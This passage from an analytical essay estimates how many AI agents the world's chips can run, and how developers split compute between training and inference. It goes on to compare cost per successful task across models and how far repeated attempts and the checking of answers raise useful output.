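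The real number of working agents could be lower. Some of the chips may sit in warehouses until builders finish the data centres. The estimate also counts every chip as running agents, although developers need many of them for training and research. In their revenue estimates, Li and Bye conservatively assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, the frontier figure would drop to between 6 million and 34 million agents. It is also unclear whether customers will want so many. However, agents often work much faster than people, so comparing them by hours worked may understate what agents get done, at least where the quality of their work is good enough.

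No single developer owns all these chips, either. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. A worldwide total is therefore an upper limit on what one leading developer could run, and the actual figure is probably much lower.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Computing power alone understates the growth in capacity to run agents, because newer chips also have better memory and better links between them. Li (2026) presents an index that includes both in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to chip sales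 and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. At that rate, the number of agents the chips can run doubles about every five and a half months, even if nobody trains a better model.

### Why the estimates differ so much

People were counting hypothetical AI workers well before agents were useful. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The reasoning needs only two numbers. If training takes T operations and one copy needs r operations a second, then the number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is

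N = T / (r × 31.5 million)

where 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. With 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP for training and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second for each copy, for example, N is about 320 million. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the chips that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario published in 2025, has a leading company running about a million superintelligent copies at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

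| Estimate | Chips counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Computing power used to train the first human-level AI | Several hundred million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for inference | 7 million digital workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's compute at the end of 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Chips shipped worldwide from 2025 through 2027 | 30 to 170 million frontier agents, or 1.9 billion cheaper ones |

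These numbers have different units. A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million people who never sleep, or about 210 million who work 40-hour weeks. In AI 2027, each copy produces 500 words a second, so the million copies together produce around 670 million tokens a second. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all 48,000 racks with the longest prompts, yet it comes from a small share of one company's computing power two years later. The forecast relies on specialized inference chips and much more efficient algorithms.

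The number of workers the chips can run varies almost a thousandfold depending on how a worker is measured alone. From the same estimate of OpenAI's capacity, Epoch AI got 80 million workers by comparing tokens with human thought and between 2.4 million and 24 million by comparing finished tasks. Other researchers compare chips with the brain. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day is enough for only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 times as large. The brain comparison is the weakest, since nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and a model may need far more or far less arithmetic than a person to do the same job.

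Counts of active agents are different from estimates of how many instances the chips can run. 智东西 reports that the research firm IDC expects 79.4 million agents to be active worldwide in 2026, and TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) puts the number in China at 4.95 million. An agent that answers three emails in the morning can be active that day while using a chip for only a few minutes, so these totals could rise a long way before the agents used up the capacity in Li's estimate.

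Much of this uncertainty doesn't affect comparisons between developers. If two developers have the same kind of chip and their models need the same amount of computing for a task, the one with three times as many chips can run three times as many instances, whether each chip supports one digital worker or fifty. An error in the number of tokens per working day changes both totals by the same factor. Differences in the kind of chip or the efficiency of the model do affect the comparison. On Nvidia's figures, a developer with 1,000 GB300s could run as many DeepSeek agents as a rival with 41,000 H200s.

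## Dividing computing power between a better model and more instances

Chips that are training a model can't run one at the same time. An AI developer therefore has to choose between a better model and more instances, much like the choice between better tanks and more tanks. The developer with $10 billion in the earlier example gave up little running capacity by spending $1 billion on training instead of $500 million. But three more doublings would take training to $8 billion and leave $2 billion for running the model. At some point before that, further improvement to the model stops being worth the instances it displaces.

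Finding that point requires some measure of what extra training is worth. In their 2025 essay on training once and deploying many times, Epoch AI's Erdil and Besiroglu derive one from two assumptions. Let T be the compute that a developer spends on training a model, I the compute it spends on running it, and f(T, I) the resulting output, such as lines of code of a certain quality. They assume that doubling I doubles the output if the model stays the same. They also assume that inference can stand in for training at a constant rate of exchange:

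f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x<sup>c</sup>)

If the developer divides its training compute by x, it can keep the same output by multiplying its inference compute by x<sup>c</sup>. With c = 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference compute, and with c = 1.5 it needs about 32 times as much.

The formula for output follows in two steps. Setting x equal to T shrinks the training compute to a single unit and gives

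f(T, I) = f(1, I·T<sup>c</sup>)

Training is now the same in every case, so output simply rises in proportion to the inference compute, which is I·T<sup>c</sup>. Therefore

f(T, I) = constant × I·T<sup>c</sup>

Extra training reduces the compute each job takes. At c = 1, a model with three times the training does a job with a third of the compute, just as the leader's model needed one attempt where the rival's needed three.

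In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, c = 1 and a developer uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for training and the same amount for inference. Doubling either amount doubles output. Doubling both doubles total compute and quadruples output, which is a case of Romer's increasing returns.

### Ways to exchange training for inference

Developers have several ways to reduce training compute by using more inference compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of how large a trade-off some of them allow. The last column of the table is the value of c that each pair of figures implies.

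| Technique | What it involves | Training compute | Inference compute | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Training a smaller model on more text | Up to 16 times more | Up to 5 times less | 0.6 |
| Pruning | Removing weights that matter little | About 10 times more | About 10 times less | 1 |
| Tree search | Exploring many lines of play before choosing a move | Up to 40 times less | Up to 40 times more | 1 |
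| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Making several attempts and picking the best | Up to 10 times less | Up to 28 times more | 1.5 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | The same, where a test quickly identifies a correct answer | Up to 1,000 times less | Up to 1 million times more | 2 |

There are no figures for two other common techniques. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, adds to the computing power used in training but reduces the amount needed to run the model. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers needs less computing power for training but more to run.

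The techniques that save inference have a c of 1 or less, and those that save training have a c of 1 or more. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that cutting either training or inference by a factor of ten requires increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten, so 1 is a reasonable round number for c.

Overtraining has become more attractive as developers run their models more. The standard recipe, known as Chinchilla after a model from 2022, calls for about 20 tokens of training text per weight. It gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, include that cost. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and producing one token takes about 2N, so a model a quarter of the size can make four attempts at a problem for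 the price of one. Suppose the large model solves a problem half the time and the small one solves it in 20% of attempts. The chance that at least one of the small model's four attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 59%

Roberts and colleagues fitted their equations to 106 models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than Chinchilla recommends. The models they then trained this way did better than those that followed Chinchilla's recommendation. However, all the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tests were simple. The scoring also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user benefits only if something can identify the right attempt.

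### Estimates of c for reasoning models

Most of the figures in the table predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compares such models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match their performance.

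Ruiloba Portilla puts c at about 1.4, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, which makes it 1.2. Even that is probably too high, because a token from a larger model takes more compute. If the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute, as the Chinchilla paper recommends, each token from the better-trained models takes 3.2 times as much compute. Inference compute then differs by a factor of about 4.5, and c is about 0.7.

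The value of c also depends on the kind of training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then train it further using rewards (reinforcement learning, or RL). Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares RL compute with inference compute, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute, which gives a c of 0.5. For pretraining, Ord cites estimates that a hundredfold increase in compute is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in inference, or a c of 1.5. The range for pretraining in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* works out to a c between 1 and 2.

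Scaling up RL nevertheless took little extra compute at first, because developers had used so little for it. In Ord's illustration, ten times as much RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute and has the same benefit as tripling inference compute, which gives a c of about 13. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5 for the same benefit, and c drops to about 0.65.

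Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. It also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which one RL method improved scores more than twice as fast as another. An improvement of that size would raise Ord's 0.5 to about 1. A developer's c therefore depends partly on its methods, and the public data can't determine it more precisely than to within a factor of about two.

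### The best split

The formula also shows how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between T and I. The following result is a derivation from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which they do not themselves use to divide a budget. Moving a small amount of compute, d, from inference to training raises output by a fraction cd/T and lowers it by a fraction d/I. At the best split these cancel out, so T = cI, and the share that goes to training is

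T / C = c / (1 + c)

At c = 1, the best share to spend on training is half. The developer with $10 billion should therefore spend $5 billion on training, far more than the $1 billion in the earlier example. Output is proportional to 5 × 5 = 25 with an even split and to 1 × 9 = 9 with the smaller training run. Smaller errors do little harm, since spending a quarter or three quarters of the budget on training still gives 75% of the maximum output.

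Epoch AI had reached the same rule in 2024 by asking how to get a given performance with the least compute. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 for each, which would cut its total from 101 units to 20 without users noticing a difference.

If T and I are both fixed shares of C, output grows as C<sup>1+c</sup>, so a lead in compute produces a more than proportional lead in output. At c = 1, a rival with half the leader's compute gets a quarter of the output, because it runs its model on half as much compute and each unit of that compute does half as much work. An army with half the budget can still buy half as many of the same tank, but if the rival spent all its compute training a model as good as the leader's, it would have none left to run it.

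| c | Best share for training | Output with half the leader's compute | Output with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 13% | 0.1% |

The last column is relevant to real competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-model developers as having about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Its guess is that learning from the leaders' outputs could make up for a several-fold difference in compute, but probably not the whole gap. If this made the rival's training compute go five times as far, the rival's output at c = 1 would be 5% of the leader's.

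### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI's spending seems to fit the rule well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that the company divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's figures show less even splits at other companies. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to press reports. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for R&D and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of the year, and its competitor Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half. Z.ai's split would be the best one only if c were about 20. A simpler explanation is that the company had few paying customers, since its revenue for those six months was $27 million.

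R&D also covers much more than T. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs that produced released models took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. Experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models took most of the rest. If OpenAI's proportion was still 10% in 2025, the company spent about ten times as much on inference as on final training runs, whereas the formula with c = 1 gives equal amounts. The spending matches the formula again if T includes experiments. Experiments do help improve the model, but nobody has shown that compute spent on them improves it as much as compute spent on training.

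The delay between training a model and running it further complicates the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. Suppose a company grows that fast, splits its compute evenly between training and running models each year, and runs each model the year after training it. It would then use four times as much compute to run each model as it used to train it. An even split within one year is therefore weak evidence that developers follow the rule.

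### Limits of the exchange

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that training and inference can replace each other only over a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). No amount of inference will make a very small model write a good legal brief. But increasing returns are still possible if the developer increases both kinds of compute together. Suppose that c = 1 and that training and inference can replace each other only while the ratio of training to inference is between 1:10 and 10:1.

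| | Training | Inference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Exchange inference for training | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Run 100 times as many instances | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The ratio never leaves the permitted range. Total compute has grown from 11 units to 110, and output has grown a hundredfold.

This can't go on forever, because every product takes some minimum amount of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that a model could not produce an original token with less than about one FLOP. GPT-5 needed at least 100 billion FLOP per token on Epoch AI's estimate, so at c = 1 it would take about 37 doublings of training compute to reach that minimum. Extra training will probably stop helping with many tasks long before then. For example, a model that already translates routine letters perfectly can't get much better at it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) notes several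 earlier warnings about diminishing returns to scaling AI. These would make c smaller as T grows, and would help a rival with less compute catch up on those tasks.

Rising output could also limit the gains by lowering prices, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. If a developer doubles its compute and produces four times as much, but has to halve its price to sell it all, its revenue only doubles.

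Erdil and Besiroglu also apply the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI makes the chips it runs on. A fixed share of the chips trains models and the rest make more chips, so a larger stock of chips means both more workers and better ones. With c = 1 and half the chips used for training, their equations imply that the growth rate rises by at least 40% each time the number of chips doubles, so the number becomes infinite in a finite time. This result assumes that output is proportional to the number of AI workers and that chips never wear out, and Erdil and Besiroglu call these assumptions unrealistic. It also assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes and that its chip factories need nothing except more chips.

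## What a better model costs to run

Price lists suggest that a unit of work costs more from a better model than from a worse one, contrary to the second premise of the copying argument. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that $300 would buy about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the open-weight Kimi K2.6. An engineer who chose Claude would give up 20 million tokens, much as the buyer of 100 Tigers gave up 142 Panzer IVs.

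List prices include profit, though, and developers' margins differ. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin was about 50% and that Moonshot sold Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. The last column of the table is based on those guesses.

| Model, May 2026 | List price per million output tokens | Rough cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | $30 | $15 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | $4 | nearly $4 |
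| GPT-5.4 mini (closed, smaller) | about $4 | about $2 |

GPT-5.5 cost customers 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6, but perhaps only four times as much to run. The running cost matters more here, because a developer that runs its own model doesn't pay itself a margin. OpenAI could also use the smaller GPT-5.4 mini wherever it was good enough.

### Three ways to use more compute on a task

The compute that a model uses on a task is a product of three numbers:

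compute per task = compute per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

A better model can be more expensive because any of them is higher.

Compute per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses to produce each token. Older designs used all their weights for every token. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion, an arrangement called a mixture of experts. At two operations per weight, each token takes about 64 billion FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates at least 100 billion for GPT-5. A mixture of experts lets a developer add weights without adding much arithmetic, but the chips still need enough memory to hold them all.

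A model that reasons at length before it answers uses more tokens per attempt, so a task can be expensive even when each token is cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extreme case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

A system makes more attempts when it runs the same job several times and picks one answer, or when an agent hands parts of the job to helper agents. Each helper uses its own tokens and often has to read the same background material first.

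Increases in all three multiply, so a model with three times the active parameters that writes five times as many tokens and makes two attempts uses 30 times as much compute per task. Some models do differ by that much. Stewart reports an estimate that the chips that could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro could run only 30 to 60 million on Claude Fable 5. To justify the chips it uses, a Fable 5 agent has to do as much work as 32 to 63 DeepSeek agents.

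That standard is hard to meet for translating routine letters, but it may be trivial to meet for finding a subtle fault in a large program, because the cheaper agents might never find the fault.

### Cost per success

A fair comparison has to count finished work instead of tokens or agents. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the price of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. Their basic formula leaves out the cost of checking the result, but they suggest adding it where it matters. With a for the price of an attempt, k for the cost of checking it and p for the chance of success,

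cost per success = (a + k) / p

Suppose a person has to check each attempt, which costs $2. A weak model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, and a strong one costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time.

weak model: (1 + 2) / 0.05 = $60

strong model: (5 + 2) / 0.8 = $8.75

The weak model needs 20 attempts on average, so the customer pays $20 for the attempts and another $40 for checking. The strong model's price could rise to $46 per attempt before its total cost matched the weak model's. Without checking costs, the limit would be $16.

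On an easy job, the weak model is cheaper instead. If it succeeds 95% of the time and the strong model 99%, each success costs $3.16 with the weak model and $7.07 with the strong one. In general, the strong model is cheaper only when its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its cost per attempt, including checking.

Erol and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They calculated the cost of a correct answer on several tests, assuming a human expert would take over any problem where that was cheaper. The table compares a small open-weight model with one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

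| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | $0.00005 | $0.0011 |
| School word problems | $0.19 | $0.11 |
| Advanced science questions | $18.58 | $8.18 |
| Competition mathematics | $15.33 | $2.03 |

The reasoning model cost over 20 times as much for addition but less than a seventh as much for competition mathematics. Most of the cost in the bottom rows is the expert's pay, so the better model saves money mainly by leaving the expert fewer problems. When Erol and colleagues used Indian wages instead of American ones, failures cost less and the comparison became slightly more favourable to small models.

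Having a model answer three or four times and taking the most common answer did not reduce the cost of a correct answer on any of the six tests.

The formula can give absurd results if it leaves out the cost of checking answers. Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the science questions at random. Each correct answer cost about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best model that wasn't guessing. But a customer would not know which guesses were right. With four options per question, about one guess in four is correct, so at $2 per check, each correct answer would cost at least $8.

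The $60 and $8.75 figures rest on two assumptions. One is that attempts are independent, so each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. A 5% success rate could instead mean that the weak model always solves one job in 20 and never solves the other 19. For those 19 jobs, p is zero and the cost per success is infinite, so running more copies of the weak model can't make up for its lower quality.

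The other assumption is that checking is reliable. Suppose the checker accepts one in 20 bad results. Of every 1,000 attempts by the weak model, about 50 are good and 950 are bad, and the checker accepts 47 or 48 of the bad ones. Almost half of the results it accepts from the weak model are therefore wrong, compared with just over 1% of those it accepts from the strong model.

The formula means that whether premise 2 of the copying argument holds depends on the job. If prices reflect compute and people do the checking, the strong model in the first example uses five times as much compute per attempt but less than a third as much per success (6.25 units against 20). With the same number of chips, its owner would finish 3.2 times as many jobs as the weak model's owner. On the easy job, the weak model's owner would finish almost five times as many as the strong model's.

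### How fast a given level gets cheaper

Comparisons over time support Premise 2 better. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly, according to price data collected by Epoch AI. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 62% correctly and cost $0.18 per million tokens, about 1/200 as much.

Estimates of how fast prices fall depend on what they hold constant. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score and found that the price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. To account for newer models writing more tokens, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on the market at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell about fivefold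 a year on GPQA Diamond and twelvefold on competition mathematics. It also fell about fivefold on a test of software engineering, but that estimate rests on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. In a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, estimates a thirtyfold fall over the previous year.

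Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu built a price index from the list prices of hundreds of models, adjusted for capability as statisticians adjust computer prices for speed. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but it did not fall in the last six months of that period. The data don't establish that the price per completed task fell.

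| Estimate | What it tracks | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to early 2025 | Price per token of the cheapest model with a given score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a test at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 times |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level | 30 times |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7 times |

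Zhu's result does not refute the others, because the index covers expensive models as well as the cheapest, and its figures for completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's record of the cheapest options. A developer deciding how to use its chips can choose the most efficient model, so the estimates based on the cheapest option are closer to its situation. Those estimates probably overstate the savings in real work, because benchmark scores leave out retries and human checking.

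One of Zhu's findings directly supports premise 2 of the copying argument, at least per token. Prices of existing models hardly move, and nearly all of the improvement comes from new models priced about the same per token as the models they surpass. The owner therefore replaces the old file with a better one and pays roughly the same to produce each token.

Only part of the fall in prices comes from lower costs. Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because many companies can host them, with closed ones. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that the computing needed for a given score fell by about a factor of three a year. The rest of the decline in prices came from better chips and competition, but competition doesn't help a developer run more instances of its own model.

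### Why the newest level stays expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. In their illustration, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. On software engineering and competition mathematics, most of the improvement remained after adjusting for cost.

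Prices also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of performance. Roodman and Bye put the initial decline at 66% a quarter, equivalent to a 75-fold drop over a year, and find that it slows to 32% a quarter after two years. They suggest that a developer can charge a premium while nobody else offers the same performance. If so, the newest level is expensive partly because its developer has a monopoly, and the developer can run the model for less than customers pay.

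The philosopher Toby Ord thinks inference costs will remain a burden. As gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarizes his argument, reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making them reason for longer, call more tools and take more steps, which adds to the cost of every use. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argues that if the first model able to match people at a job needs a huge amount of inference for each task, its owner will be able to run relatively few copies at first, and its arrival will have less impact than early estimates of hundreds of millions of copies implied.

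Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that the burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Denain cited results from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which newer models could match an earlier score with much less reasoning.

Denain's reply still leaves a period in which instances are scarce. Suppose a new capability takes 100 times too much compute per task for the developer to deploy it widely. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, and the developer's capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for the world, the number of instances grows about tenfold a year. Wide deployment would then take about two years.

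| Time since the capability first appeared | Instances, as a share of wide deployment |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| One year | 10% |
| Two years | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues describe open-weight models as trailing the best closed ones by a few months to a year, which is less than the two years the leader needs to reach wide deployment in this example. If a rival caught up after one year, the leader could by then run only a tenth of the instances it wanted. A lead in quality becomes a large lead in the number of instances only if it lasts longer than the new capability takes to become cheap. The starting factor of 100 is arbitrary. With a factor of 10, the leader would reach wide deployment in one year, and if the capability needed no extra inference, it would do so immediately.

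### When there aren't enough chips

The argument so far depends on compute being available to anyone willing to pay for it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The demand figure comes from the growth in tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. It is a weak proxy because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens came from small models.

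Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers alone might use. Of about 30 million engineers, 47%, or 14 million, used AI daily in mid-2025. If each of them used as many tokens as the average Meta employee, together they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If each spent Apple's $300 a day on Kimi K2.6, they would need 4 billion. Nvidia's newest racks could supply between 500 million and 20 billion, depending on prompt length.

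With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples every year. Demand was already eight times supply under the least favourable combination of these figures, and would take more than four years to catch up with supply under the most favourable. The estimates leave out other chips, which add to supply, and other users, who add to demand, so a general shortage in 2026 was plausible but can't be established from them. Li's later figure of 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents is closer to the growth in demand but still below it. An overview of AI chips in Epoch AI's *Publications*, updated in November 2026, describes demand as still exceeding supply.

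The shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of the problem, because large models and long prompts both use a lot of it. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to affect long-running agents first, and the copying argument depends most on these agents.

Prices give mixed evidence of scarcity. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid for tokens fell from $1.15 per million in March to 68 cents by September. That suggests there was no shortage. But the share of usage that went to frontier models also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September, and businesses that switch to cheaper models bring down the average even if the best models cost as much as before. Epoch AI had predicted such a shift, with prices rising for large models and everyday users moving to small ones.

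Developers ration access with limits as well as prices. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas during peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times, and Moonshot closed Kimi K3 to new subscribers. Epoch AI expects developers to reserve their largest models for the most valuable uses, such as programming. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models could narrow to a small group of users and organizations with large budgets. Most people might still be better off each year, since next year's small model may match this year's best.

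The owner of the model can put its own research ahead of paying customers in any such queue, but it loses the revenue they would have brought in. It can also run different models for different jobs. Suppose that its chips can run 3,000 agents on a small model or 100 on a large one. If it gives a fifth of the chips to the large model, it can run 20 large agents on jobs that the small model can't do and 2,400 small ones on everything else. It can change this mix from day to day, depending on how many hard problems it has, whereas an army that mixes Tigers and Panzer IVs has to set the proportions when it orders the tanks.

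## When more instances produce more results

A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many instances of its model. The third premise of the copying argument is that the developer will then get about twice as much useful work. That depends on the work, and the premise is safest when the jobs are independent. If one instance translates 50 letters an hour, 1,000 instances translate 50,000, because none of them has to wait for another or use what another has written. Adding instances keeps increasing output until there are no more letters to translate.

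Some large jobs split into pieces that are nearly as separate. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner began writing the Zig version in April 2021. Five years later, Claude agents translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

Translating a program suits many agents because the old program already defines what each piece has to do, but the pieces still have to fit together. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, points to Sumner's use of trial runs and adversarial review, in which some agents look for faults in the work of others. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job. We can't tell from a single rewrite how long it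 would have taken with half as many agents or a weaker model.

### Many attempts at one problem

An owner can also put many instances on the same problem and keep whichever answer works. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

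| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 0.1% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 10% | 0 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 0 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% | 0 |

When success is unlikely, doubling the number of attempts almost doubles the chance of success, as the third premise requires. Once success is nearly certain, further attempts add little. If the model can't solve the problem, every attempt is wasted.

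*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, changes with the number of attempts. On a set of real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Several attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than one with a stronger model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

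On programming-contest problems, 10,000 attempts raised the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, from 0.02% to 7.1%. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts, as in the last column of the table.

A real set of problems mixes easy ones with nearly impossible ones, and this slows the gains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the formula describes each problem well, but the average over many problems improves much more slowly. Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> over that range, which is

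1 / (k + 1)

Suppose each problem has a probability p of being solved on any one independent attempt, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. Nine attempts then leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 leave 1%. If p were 50% for every problem, seven attempts would be enough to leave less than 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup>, the unsolved share after k attempts eventually falls as k<sup>−b</sup>. With b = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

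*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. At the measured success rates, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

### Picking out the right answer

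A correct attempt is useful only if something can recognize it. A proof checker does this for formal proofs, but most work has nothing so reliable. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 attempts to 10,000 on mathematics problems, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then chose one answer per problem without knowing the solutions, either by taking the most common answer or by using another model to score the attempts. The larger gain in accuracy from the extra attempts, across both methods, was from 40.5% to 41.4%. As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains, a vote returns the model's most common answer, so more attempts don't help if that answer is wrong.

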